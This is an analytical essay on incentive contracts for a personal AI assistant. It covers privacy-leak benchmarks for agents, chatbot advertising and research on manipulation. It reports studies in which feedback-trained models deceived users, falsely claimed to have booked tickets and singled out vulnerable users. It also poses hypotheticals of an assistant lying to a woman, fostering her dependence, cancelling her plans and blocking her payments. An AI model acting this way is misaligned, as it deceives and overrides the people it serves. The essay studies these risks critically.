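Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, derives the standard formula for how strongly pay should depend on the measured outcome. Let the score be s = e + ε, where e is the benefit that the agent's effort produces and ε is noise, meaning luck and measurement error. The agent receives a + bs, and its effort costs it ce²/2. It also dislikes uncertain income, which is as bad for it as a certain loss of rb²σ²/2. It therefore chooses e to maximise

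a + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

which gives e = b/c. The fixed part a only moves money between the two sides, so the best b is the one that maximises their joint gain, e − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2. Substituting e = b/c and setting the derivative to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

Here r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose rcσ² is initially 1, and the joint gain would be $120 a month if the payer could measure the agent's work perfectly.

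| Variance of the noise | b | Benefit of the agent's effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | $160 | $53 | $27 | $80 |
| Original | 0.50 | $120 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Double | 0.33 | $80 | $13 | $27 | $40 |

Halving the noise is worth $20 a month to the two sides together, and doubling it to protect the woman's privacy costs them $20.

These figures are for an agent that is quite averse to risk. A provider with thousands of clients is much less exposed to one client's bad luck. If rcσ² is only 0.1, then b is 0.91, and it changes only to 0.95 if the noise halves or 0.83 if it doubles. In this model, large providers should therefore lose little by offering more privacy. Companies also often ignore useful information when they set pay. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives' bonuses,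 which often don't allow for how well the rest of the industry did.

Under limited liability, extra information can be valuable even when the agent doesn't mind risk. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies contracts that can also pay for results halfway through a job. In one example, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation, and passing makes success certain. If the teacher pays 2 for passing and 0.1 for a working program, she expects to keep 2.66. If she pays only for a working program, she can expect to keep at most 2.53. Paying for the halfway result brings no gain when it shows only how likely success is and nothing about what the agent did.

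This suggests the payer should monitor the agent's work where it can, and the woman as little as possible. A record that the assistant checked a new prescription against her other medicines is better evidence of effort than a month of data about her mood. But paying only for such records would reward the assistant for checks whether or not they helped her, so the payer still needs some measure of how she is doing.

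### A cost that neither side counts

Suppose a bathroom sensor would halve the noise, and the woman would pay $30 a month not to have it. In the model, the payer's payoff is the measured benefit minus the fee, and the provider's is the fee minus the costs of effort and risk. Neither payoff includes her dislike of the sensor. The payer and provider together gain $20 a month by installing it, so they do, even though her $30 loss makes the total change a loss of $10 a month.

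This can easily happen when someone else pays for her care, as Medicare does in ACCESS. If she pays for it herself and understands what the sensor records, she can refuse the sensor. But the assistant may decide what to record after she has signed. With b fixed at 0.5, the sensor reduces the provider's cost of risk from $30 to $15 a month. Her measured score stays the same, although she is $30 worse off. This breaks the improvement-only condition, because the provider gains while her welfare falls.

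One remedy is to charge the provider for the loss of privacy. The person being served could set a monthly price for each kind of data the provider collects. If she charged $30 for data from the bathroom sensor, a provider that saves only $15 a month by using it would leave it out. But people don't know in advance what a piece of data will reveal, and a person who is short of money may sell her privacy cheaply.

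### Control and context

How much privacy she loses depends on what privacy is. Under one influential definition, associated with the legal scholar Alan Westin, she has privacy to the extent that she controls who learns what about her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum instead proposed contextual integrity, which *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises as the view that sharing information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her drinking on condition that the doctor keeps it confidential.

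The two definitions sometimes disagree about the assistant. If she collapses and it gives the paramedics a list of her medicines, she hasn't chosen to share the list, but the flow fits the setting. Suppose instead that she ticked a box when she signed up, and the provider sends her insurer a record of her falls. She had formal control, though a defender of the control view could reply that ticking a box she hadn't read gave her no real control. The disclosure clearly violates contextual integrity, because she told the assistant about her falls to get help, not so that the insurer could set her premium.

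The control view works better when the norms are unclear. If she asks the assistant not to tell her daughter about a fall, families would disagree about whether the daughter ought to know, but under the control view her wish settles the matter. Contextual integrity also offers little guidance about sending bathroom data to whoever calculates the assistant's pay, because there are no settled norms for this, and providers could create new ones by making the practice common. It seems safest to require both, so that information goes only where it fits the setting and she can still refuse, with exceptions for emergencies that she agrees to beforehand.

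### What agents disclose in ordinary tasks

Even if the provider collects data only for good reasons, the assistant may pass it on by accident. Researchers have tested this by giving agents access to invented email, calendars and documents, asking for an ordinary task, and checking what they sent to whom. According to *PrivacyFlow*, AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, puts sensitive data in the task instructions and counts any use of that data as a leak, whoever receives it. More recent tests use contextual integrity, so whether it is wrong to send a fact can depend on who receives it.

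*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios, each specifying what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. The agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though Gemini was also the best at including what the recipient needed. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused 42% of the tasks and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

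Some of the leaks are debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send Nora the remaining items as a status update. The agent sent her all 12 items, including ones about a vet and a dry-cleaner, and the researchers counted four of them as leaks. A human assistant might well have done the same after such a vague request. But in another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

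*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with more recent models. It used 936 tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and covered 12 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks with one kind of software and 45.0% with another. When each task was run five times, the share with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. This matters for an assistant that does similar errands every week.

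The agents guarded some kinds of information much better than others.

| Type of information | Average share leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card information | 17.1% |

These agents would therefore protect the woman's card number better than the fact that she dislikes her son-in-law or has booked a week at a clinic. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines a subtler failure, in which agents combine harmless information from several tools and infer something sensitive that the task didn't require. An assistant might use a grocery order, a missed appointment and a pharmacy receipt to infer that the woman has a drinking problem, and then mention it to her daughter.

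These percentages greatly overstate how often agents leak in everyday use. Goel and Gurevych used a search that favoured scenarios in which other agents leaked, and they advise readers to treat the rates as a ranking. Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, reports lower violation rates, from 15.8% to 50.9%. It also finds that agents reveal more when they write to superiors than to subordinates.

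None of these agents earned anything by leaking, so the leaks suggest carelessness rather than greed. Instructions can partly correct this. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions, one of which made the agent name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. On the tasks the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents also included more of what the recipient needed. A separate AI filter that removed sensitive material from finished messages also cut leaks, but it reduced the share of messages with all the required information from 63% to 23%. Instructions may help much less when the provider profits from the leaks.

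### Money from what the assistant knows

Advertising is the most visible way for providers to earn money from what users tell an assistant. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in September, and that they appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan.

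OpenAI's stated principles include keeping conversations private from advertisers and answers independent of advertisements, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. A separate model reads the conversation, summarises it and searches for suitable advertisements. It considers what an advertiser will pay only after judging that the advertisement would be useful to the user, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. OpenAI also says it keeps advertisements out of sensitive conversations, such as those about a user's own health.

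Reports of how much personal data ChatGPT's advertising system uses changed within a few months. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system chose advertisements based on the current topic and did not use past chats or memories. By October, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, it also used "nonsensitive information" from past conversations if the user had switched on personalised advertising, an option not available at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Advertisers see only aggregate results, not what users wrote. But they can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular groups if more than 25,000 entries match, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, a Russian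 report on tests by the news site 404 Media.

How much privacy a rule protects depends on what it counts as sensitive. A rule that excludes conversations about the woman's health would exclude her questions about a diagnosis, but perhaps not a shopping list that reveals the same illness. The agents Guo and colleagues tested were worst at protecting preferences and bookings, the information many advertisers would most like to have.

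The money at stake per person is still small. A billion dollars a year spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is about 83 cents each, though many of them see no advertisements. An assistant that manages someone's affairs could earn far more from a single purchase. Suppose a shop would sell a user a hearing aid for $900, but the assistant's provider tells the shop that she would pay $1,500. The shop charges her $1,400 and gives the provider $300 of the extra $500. At $10 a point, the provider would need six months of perfect scores to earn as much from her welfare. Her score might not fall, because she may never learn that the price could have been lower.

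Some customers may prefer a provider that gives up this income. Anthropic ran commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl that mocked advertising in chatbots. According to AdExchanger, daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to roughly 225,000 by the middle of February. The publicity could explain much of that rise, whatever people thought about privacy. Gwern (2025) argues in *Guardian Angels* that providers have an incentive to "farm you with ads and subscriptions", and proposes a personal model that adopts one user's values and preferences. A company selling such a model would still need revenue, so its contract would have to rule out the hearing-aid deal.

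### What each remedy leaves the agent to gain

| Remedy | What the agent can still gain by closer observation | What it can still gain from the data elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Little, after the first few days | Whatever the sampled days reveal |
| Measurement sealed from the agent | Nothing, if it can't choose what gets measured | Whatever it learns while working for her |
| Local processing | More accurate pay | Little, if only the score leaves her device |
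| Added statistical noise | Less than before | Less from the reported scores, but as much from its own records |
| Deletion | More accurate pay | Anything it can earn before the data disappears |
| Ban on other revenue | More accurate pay | Nothing, if somebody enforces it |

Random sampling works because the first few observations reduce the error most. Suppose the woman's daily scores within a 30-day month have a variance of 3. An average over 3 random days estimates the month's average with a variance of 0.9. Observing 10 days cuts this to 0.2, and watching her for the remaining 20 days removes only the last 0.2. As with Hanson's inspectors, the agent must not know which days are sampled.

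With sealed measurement, an independent organisation collects the readings and gives the agent and its provider only the final score, so they can't sell the readings. But the agent then has less to learn from. If the user's score falls from 3 to 0, the agent isn't told why. Sealing the measurement also doesn't protect the prescriptions and bank statements that the agent already handles as part of its job.

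Local processing keeps the raw data on a device in her home. The device calculates the score and sends out only that number. This protects her only if she, or someone she trusts, controls the software, since an update from the provider could make the device send more. It also wouldn't have prevented the leaks in the experiments, where agents put private facts into messages they were supposed to send.

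Under the earlier formula, adding enough noise to the score to double the variance lowers b from 0.5 to 0.33 and the joint gain from $60 to $40. The added noise also weakens the reason to watch her, because closer monitoring can't remove it. Halving the original noise would now raise the joint gain by only $8, to $48.

Strong protection needs much more noise than this. Differential privacy, a standard introduced by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. On a scale from −5 to 5, a common version of it would add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 points, enough to hide any single score. But the same noise hardly matters when it is added to the total for 1,000 clients. If they average 3 points each, the provider earns about $30,000 a month at $10 a point, and the noise typically shifts this by about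 $140. Each extra point for the woman still adds $10 to the total, so the provider has as much reason as before to help her. Someone trustworthy has to add up the scores first, and the protection weakens with every monthly report.

Deleting the data limits how long the provider can exploit it, but doesn't undo an earlier sale or affect a model already trained on it. Deletion also conflicts with deferred pay, since the payer may need evidence at the end of the year if the two sides disagree about a score. Keeping the monthly scores and deleting the raw readings after a short period for complaints would meet most of that need.

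A ban on other revenue directly addresses the hearing-aid deal. It has to cover commissions, payments to related companies and the use of her data to improve other products, or the provider will move the income there. The provider might raise its fee to make up for the loss, but if it gave up only advertising, the increase would be tiny, at 83 cents a year. Enforcement is harder, because a shop and a provider can hide a payment for information inside an ordinary business contract. An auditor would need access to the provider's accounts and to a sample of the assistant's purchases, with her name removed, to check whether clients like her were paying more than other people for the same things.

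## How an agent can gain by changing or controlling the principal

The more an assistant knows about the woman it serves, the better it can judge what would persuade her. The easiest way to raise its payoff may be to change what she wants, make itself hard to replace, or make her decisions for her. Strict privacy rules don't remove this danger, because the assistant needs much of what it knows about her to do its work.

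### Manipulation, dependence and control

An agent manipulates a person when it changes her wishes or beliefs to raise its own payoff. Suppose the woman scores 1 a month and misses her sister, who lives far away. Each monthly visit would raise her score to 3 and earn the provider another $20, at $10 a point, but cost $25 to arrange. The assistant could instead tell her, falsely, that her sister finds visits tiring. She would be upset and score −2 that month, then stop hoping for visits and score 2 from then on. Over a year, the provider would lose $30 in the first month and gain $110 over the other eleven, so any payoff based on how satisfied she is at the time rewards the lie.

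This payoff might not even break the improvement-only condition. If welfare depends only on how she feels, the lie has left her better off over the year. If it depends on whether her desires are satisfied, she is probably worse off, because she wanted to see her sister and presumably didn't want to be deceived.

Dependence means she comes to need the agent. Suppose the assistant keeps her bills in a system that only it can follow, and never tells her when they are due. This doesn't change the monthly payment if her contract fixed the baseline at the start, but the stepwise baseline would reward it, because the assistant's credit grows as she becomes less able to manage alone. Renewal fees also reward dependence, even without a score, because she will pay more to keep an assistant she can't do without.

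An agent controls the principal when it makes her decisions for her. If she once fell at a dance class, and the assistant's payoff depends on her falls and blood pressure, the assistant gains by cancelling her place without asking. Any payoff that depends on results but not on who chose them can reward this. The incentive is strongest when the assistant makes better decisions than she does.

Each of these losses can happen without the others. A manipulated person may still make every decision herself. Someone who depends on an assistant may still have accurate beliefs and her own aims. The woman whose class disappeared may know what happened and be furious about it.

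### Which self should judge the result

The lie has left the woman content not to see her sister, an idea that would have horrified her before. To say whether the assistant did well, we have to decide which of these judgements counts. Most methods of training AI treat preferences as fixed, so they don't address this question.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model contains the possible states of the world, the agent's possible actions, and the cognitive states that the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what the agent does. Each action can change both the world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's total reward is then

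R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

and the designer must say which θ to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but once he became a believer he would rate it at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three steps are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an agent that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet and would become one with enough encouragement from his AI assistant, but he would then hate it.

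Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge.

| Who judges each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | The agent converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The agent converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | Early wishes become locked in, and Derek ends up in a life he hates |
| The person as he would have become without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping him change for the better, and may still push Derek into poetry |
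| The person at that moment, if the agent leaves his preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The agent offers clickbait and can do less useful work |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still push him away from that version |
| Every version he could become | Often only inaction is allowed |

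Recommendation systems that learn from clicks implicitly use the first rule in the table. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to judging by the person at the end. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter people or hide information from them.

The rule in the bottom row applies the improvement-only condition to every version of the person, so the agent may only act in ways that each version considers at least as good as if the agent had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues show that every other rule in the table can produce an agent whose existence is harmful according to at least one version. But Bob's two versions disagree so completely that the agent can't do anything for him under the bottom row's rule.

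Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal structure of a case doesn't show which influence is acceptable, which makes it harder to choose a rule. Suppose the 78-year-old woman refuses a hearing aid, and the assistant keeps encouraging her until she tries it. She dislikes the first month but is glad of it from then on. We could give her case exactly the same numbers as Bob's, and a rule that stops the agent from converting Bob would then also stop it from persuading her to try the hearing aid.

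Whether manipulation is profitable also depends on the length of the contract. The lie about her sister is profitable only if the contract lasts more than four months, and over five years it earns the provider $560. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind. If the changed person gives higher rewards on average than the unchanged one ever could, an agent judged moment by moment will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. Long contracts protected her from a provider that might gamble with her life, because it had future income to lose, but they also make manipulation more profitable. Short contracts are also risky because clickbait brings in money at once and the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for that reason.

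A workable compromise would be to let her approve kinds of influence in advance. She might allow the assistant to nag her about her hearing and her medicines, but not to comment on her family. Her earlier self could then reject a method of influence without preventing her preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions don't assign values to changes from one cognitive state to another. She also can't approve or forbid changes she never thought of.

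### Payoffs that ignore changes in her wishes

Another approach lets the assistant talk to her but ensures that it earns nothing by changing her mind. Researchers check whether a payoff has this property by drawing a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent may have an incentive to observe or control.

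The diagram has a node for each of the agent's decisions, each payoff, and each other relevant variable. Arrows show which nodes affect which, and they never form a loop. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could use that variable as a means of raising its payoff. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests a thought experiment to detect one: let the agent's decision affect the variable and nothing else, and see whether the payoff changes. On the diagram, this is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the payoff. For the lie, the chain is

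what the assistant says → what she wants → her rating → the payoff

Designers can remove this incentive by making the agent's reward independent of any changes it causes in the principal. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and can gain by changing users' opinions, because their opinions affect what they click on. If designers instead reward the system for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, it still has a reason to offer posts that people like but no longer gains by changing their opinions.

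*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises this. The designer marks some parts of the world as delicate, meaning the agent shouldn't use them as a means to an end. The agent's reward then counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate parts. If the woman's wishes and beliefs are delicate, the payoff depends on how she would have rated the month if the assistant hadn't altered them. She would still have missed her sister and rated the month 1, so the assistant gains nothing by lying.

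The payoff no longer rewards the agent for changing her mind, but it doesn't penalize the agent for the lie either. The month in which she was upset used to cost the provider $30, and the payoff now ignores that cost because it also came through her beliefs. If she calls the assistant every day to ask about a visit, and the lie would stop the calls, telling it would save the provider a little money.

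The method also depends on an accurate diagram, a correct list of delicate variables and a good estimate of what she would have wanted. An estimate based on her original wishes goes out of date. One based on how her wishes would have developed without the assistant has the weakness shown in the table above, that persuading her to try the hearing aid earns nothing, however glad she is later. The diagram also has to include every source of income, because a provider whose score doesn't reward it for changing her wishes may still earn a shop's commission from the change.

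### What models learn from users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

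There were four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs, and gave it good ratings if it supported the wish. In the second, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

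Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking assistant falsely told users that it had booked their tickets, or tried to talk them out of travelling. Models told users less about the risks when they were unsure about trying something harmful, and strongly agreed with users' political views, whatever they were. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

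Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users gave ratings that rewarded harm. Those users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When they made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them, encouraged their harmful wishes and treated everyone else properly. It did so even when the users weren't described as gullible.

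Suppose an agent is paid by its total score across 100 clients, and encouraging a bad habit gains a point from each of 2 vulnerable clients but loses a point from each of the other 98. Encouraging the habit in everyone loses 96 points, while encouraging it only in the two gains 2, so the agent will learn to tell them apart if it can. Paid raters are somewhat safer from this than users, as Williams and colleagues note, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. An assistant that has read a user's messages for a year has far more information about that user.

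Two remedies did less than the researchers had hoped. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the several versions of its instructions worked best in every setting. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was worse at spotting. In the therapy setting, the model became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

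Tests for flattery and toxic language often found no change in the trained models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores in the therapy setting were the same as before training. An auditor who samples a provider's clients at random would also struggle to detect the problem, since 49 of every 50 conversations would look fine.

The evidence has weaknesses. The users were simulated, the models are old and small by 2026 standards, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with first-time harmful choices unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which models trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that models target vulnerable users.

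### Loss of agency in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a person loses power over her situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. AI models read the conversations so that no person had to, and rated how far each could lead to such a loss.

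False beliefs and borrowed values roughly correspond to manipulation, although the assistant may gain nothing from them. Actions that don't fit the user's values correspond to control, though users in the study had usually asked the assistant to decide. The study treats dependence as a warning sign rather than a harm in itself.

| What the raters found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
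| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, about software development | Under 1% |

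Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The higher rates for relationships and health matter more for a personal assistant, because its conversations are often about such subjects.

In the worst cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Other users asked it to write entire messages to their partners and sent what it wrote. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". About a quarter of users who showed moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no other support. One group of heavily dependent users asked it basic questions such as whether to shower or eat first.

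Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three losses, and in those where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. A payoff based on satisfaction would therefore discourage the assistant from writing messages the woman regrets, but reward it for false beliefs she never discovers. Asking her again after six months would catch more of the regret, but not those false beliefs.

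The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the product. The study judges each conversation separately, so it misses most of what users did afterwards. In a set of conversations checked by humans, over 95% of the AI ratings were within one step of the human rating, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale.

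Higher ratings don't necessarily lead to a worse model. A preference model predicts which answers people prefer, and Anthropic trains one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over, generated 32 answers to each, and let such a preference model pick the best. The chosen answers took over about as often as answers picked without it, so the preference model neither worsened nor corrected the problem.

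All these patterns also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

### Does serving her intentions wear down her agency?

In the cases so far, the agent has gained by lying, flattering or meddling. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a truthful and obedient system would also erode people's agency if it aimed only to do what they intend.

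1. People's intentions don't arise independently of the world. Upbringing, culture and other people shape them, and AI systems can too.
2. Feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control. Experiments show that people sometimes feel responsible for things they didn't cause, so they may not notice when something else steers their choices.
3. A good life requires agency, meaning that a person has several worthwhile goals open to her and the means to reach them.
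4. A system that aims at approval does better if people are easy to predict and please, so optimisation favours simpler wishes and fewer options.
5. Over many interactions, people therefore lose options without noticing.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI system should account for human agency separately from the task it is doing. To show how agency can be lost, they simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The value she places on each action drifts at random, and over 10,000 steps she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI system that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most and slightly raises the value she places on it. This nudge is 1/200 as strong as the random drift, but she ends up choosing a single action almost all the time.

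The simulation shows that a tiny bias can have a large effect if it always pushes in the same direction. But it can't prove the fourth premise, because the programmers assumed that premise when they made each recommendation raise the value of the thing recommended. A real assistant might get more approval by suggesting something new. The simulated person also gets far more reward after her options disappear. Someone who thinks only experience matters could say that she has found what she likes. A payoff based on her satisfaction would rise whether or not that view is right, so we couldn't use it to settle the question.

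Their proposed measure of agency adds up the value of each goal open to her. To keep gains in one goal from offsetting losses in another, it multiplies the remaining value of any goal that has become worse by a factor ζ, which the designer chooses. Suppose she has three goals worth 4, 3 and 3, a total of 10, and an action would double the first to 8 and cut the last to 1. A plain sum rises to 12, which favors the action. With ζ = −2, the last goal counts as −2 and the total falls to 9, so the agent doesn't act. But if the agent can destroy the last goal completely, its remaining value is 0, which multiplying by −2 doesn't change. The total is then 11, so the agent does best by destroying the goal. Subtracting a penalty in proportion to the value lost, like the penalty for counterfactual harm, would avoid this.

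A reader of a blog summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having good options, so an AI system that learns what people value will learn to preserve those options. The reply was that agency needs special priority because values are flexible, and a system that trades one value against another will keep giving up whatever is hardest to satisfy. Both could be right, but about different systems. A system that understands a person's love of independence might protect it, while one paid by her monthly rating has a reason to change it if that is easier than satisfying it.

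Mitelut and colleagues agree with the objection that people often give up freedoms for safety, but ask who would decide how much to give up to AI and whether doing so would ever be safe. Another objection is that nobody could calculate every effect of an action on everyone's future options, so they suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A third is that basic needs such as hunger are hard to change. Mitelut and colleagues reply that a person can have all of these needs met and still have little say over her life.

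Another problem is that they want AI systems, not people, to judge these effects, since people may not notice what they are losing. The woman's assistant would then decide how many options she should have. If she wanted to give up driving and move in with her daughter, the assistant might resist to preserve her freedom, and that resistance would itself be a form of control.

### An assistant that may overrule her

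Robin Hanson has considered giving an agent that power openly. A person would hire an agent that could stop her from doing something even after failing to persuade her not to. To keep the agent accountable, she would limit it to cases where it could convince her later, given enough time to argue. Hanson compares the agent to a wise uncle whose advice often sounds wrong at first, but who can usually explain it later. Companies offering such agents could advertise how often their customers came to agree. The customer might also be able to overrule the agent by paying a large penalty fixed in advance.

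The idea works well in some cases. Suppose a man calls the woman, says he is her grandson and asks for $5,000 for bail. The assistant blocks the payment and, the next morning, puts her through to her real grandson, who is at home. She is grateful.

Suppose her real grandson asks for $5,000 to open a bicycle shop. She can afford it and wants to help. The assistant, whose payoff depends partly on her savings, blocks the payment and spends three weeks telling her how often small shops fail, until she agrees that blocking it was right. The assistant has passed the same test. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, the judge is the person at the end, and the assistant has had three weeks to shape her opinion. She also never finds out how the shop would have done, so she can judge the decision only by the assistant's arguments.

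A published record wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose two companies each block 100 decisions, of which 60 were mistakes and 40 were sensible. One presents both sides fairly and later wins agreement on 57 of the mistakes and 4 of the sensible decisions, a success rate of 61%. The other argues as persuasively as it can and wins agreement on 58 of the mistakes and 34 of the sensible decisions, a rate of 92%. Customers who go by the record will choose the second company. Hanson's test is more reliable with an uncle, because he has limited time and skill and will keep seeing her at family gatherings.

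Hanson sees a harder problem when the agent never convinces the person. She might choose an agent by how it had treated other people, but he admits this sounds tricky. He also raises the worry that, once such agents were legal, others might impose them on people with mental illness, debts or criminal convictions. An old woman whose family thinks she is failing would be another likely candidate.

A safer version would let the assistant delay a decision but not forbid it. It could hold a large payment for 48 hours, show her its evidence, and let someone with no stake in the outcome argue the other side. This would still have stopped the false grandson. She could list in advance the kinds of decision it may delay, just as she lists the kinds of influence she allows. The company could let a random tenth of the small decisions the assistant would have delayed go ahead at once, and later ask her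 whether she regretted them. Her answers would show how often the assistant's warnings were right, which the company can't learn from her agreement after an argument.

Hanson's penalty can also give the provider a bad incentive. If the user pays the provider $200 each time she overrules the assistant, the provider earns most by blocking the things she wants most. The money should go to someone with no influence over what the assistant blocks, and the provider's own pay shouldn't rise with the number of times she overrules it.

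## Rewarding the agent for the principal's power to choose

An assistant whose payoff depends on the woman's wishes can gain by changing them. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding it for how much she can achieve, whatever she wants. The assistant wouldn't need to know whether she wants to visit her sister or stay at home, because it would earn more if she were able to do either. If the measure worked, the assistant would gain nothing by manipulating her, making her dependent on it or taking over her decisions.

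### Control measured in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If A is what she does and S is the state it leads to, then

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S) is how unsure an observer would be about where she will end up, and H(S | A) is how unsure the observer would be after learning what she chose. The difference is how much uncertainty her choice removes. "Largest possible" means the largest difference across all ways of assigning probabilities to her actions.

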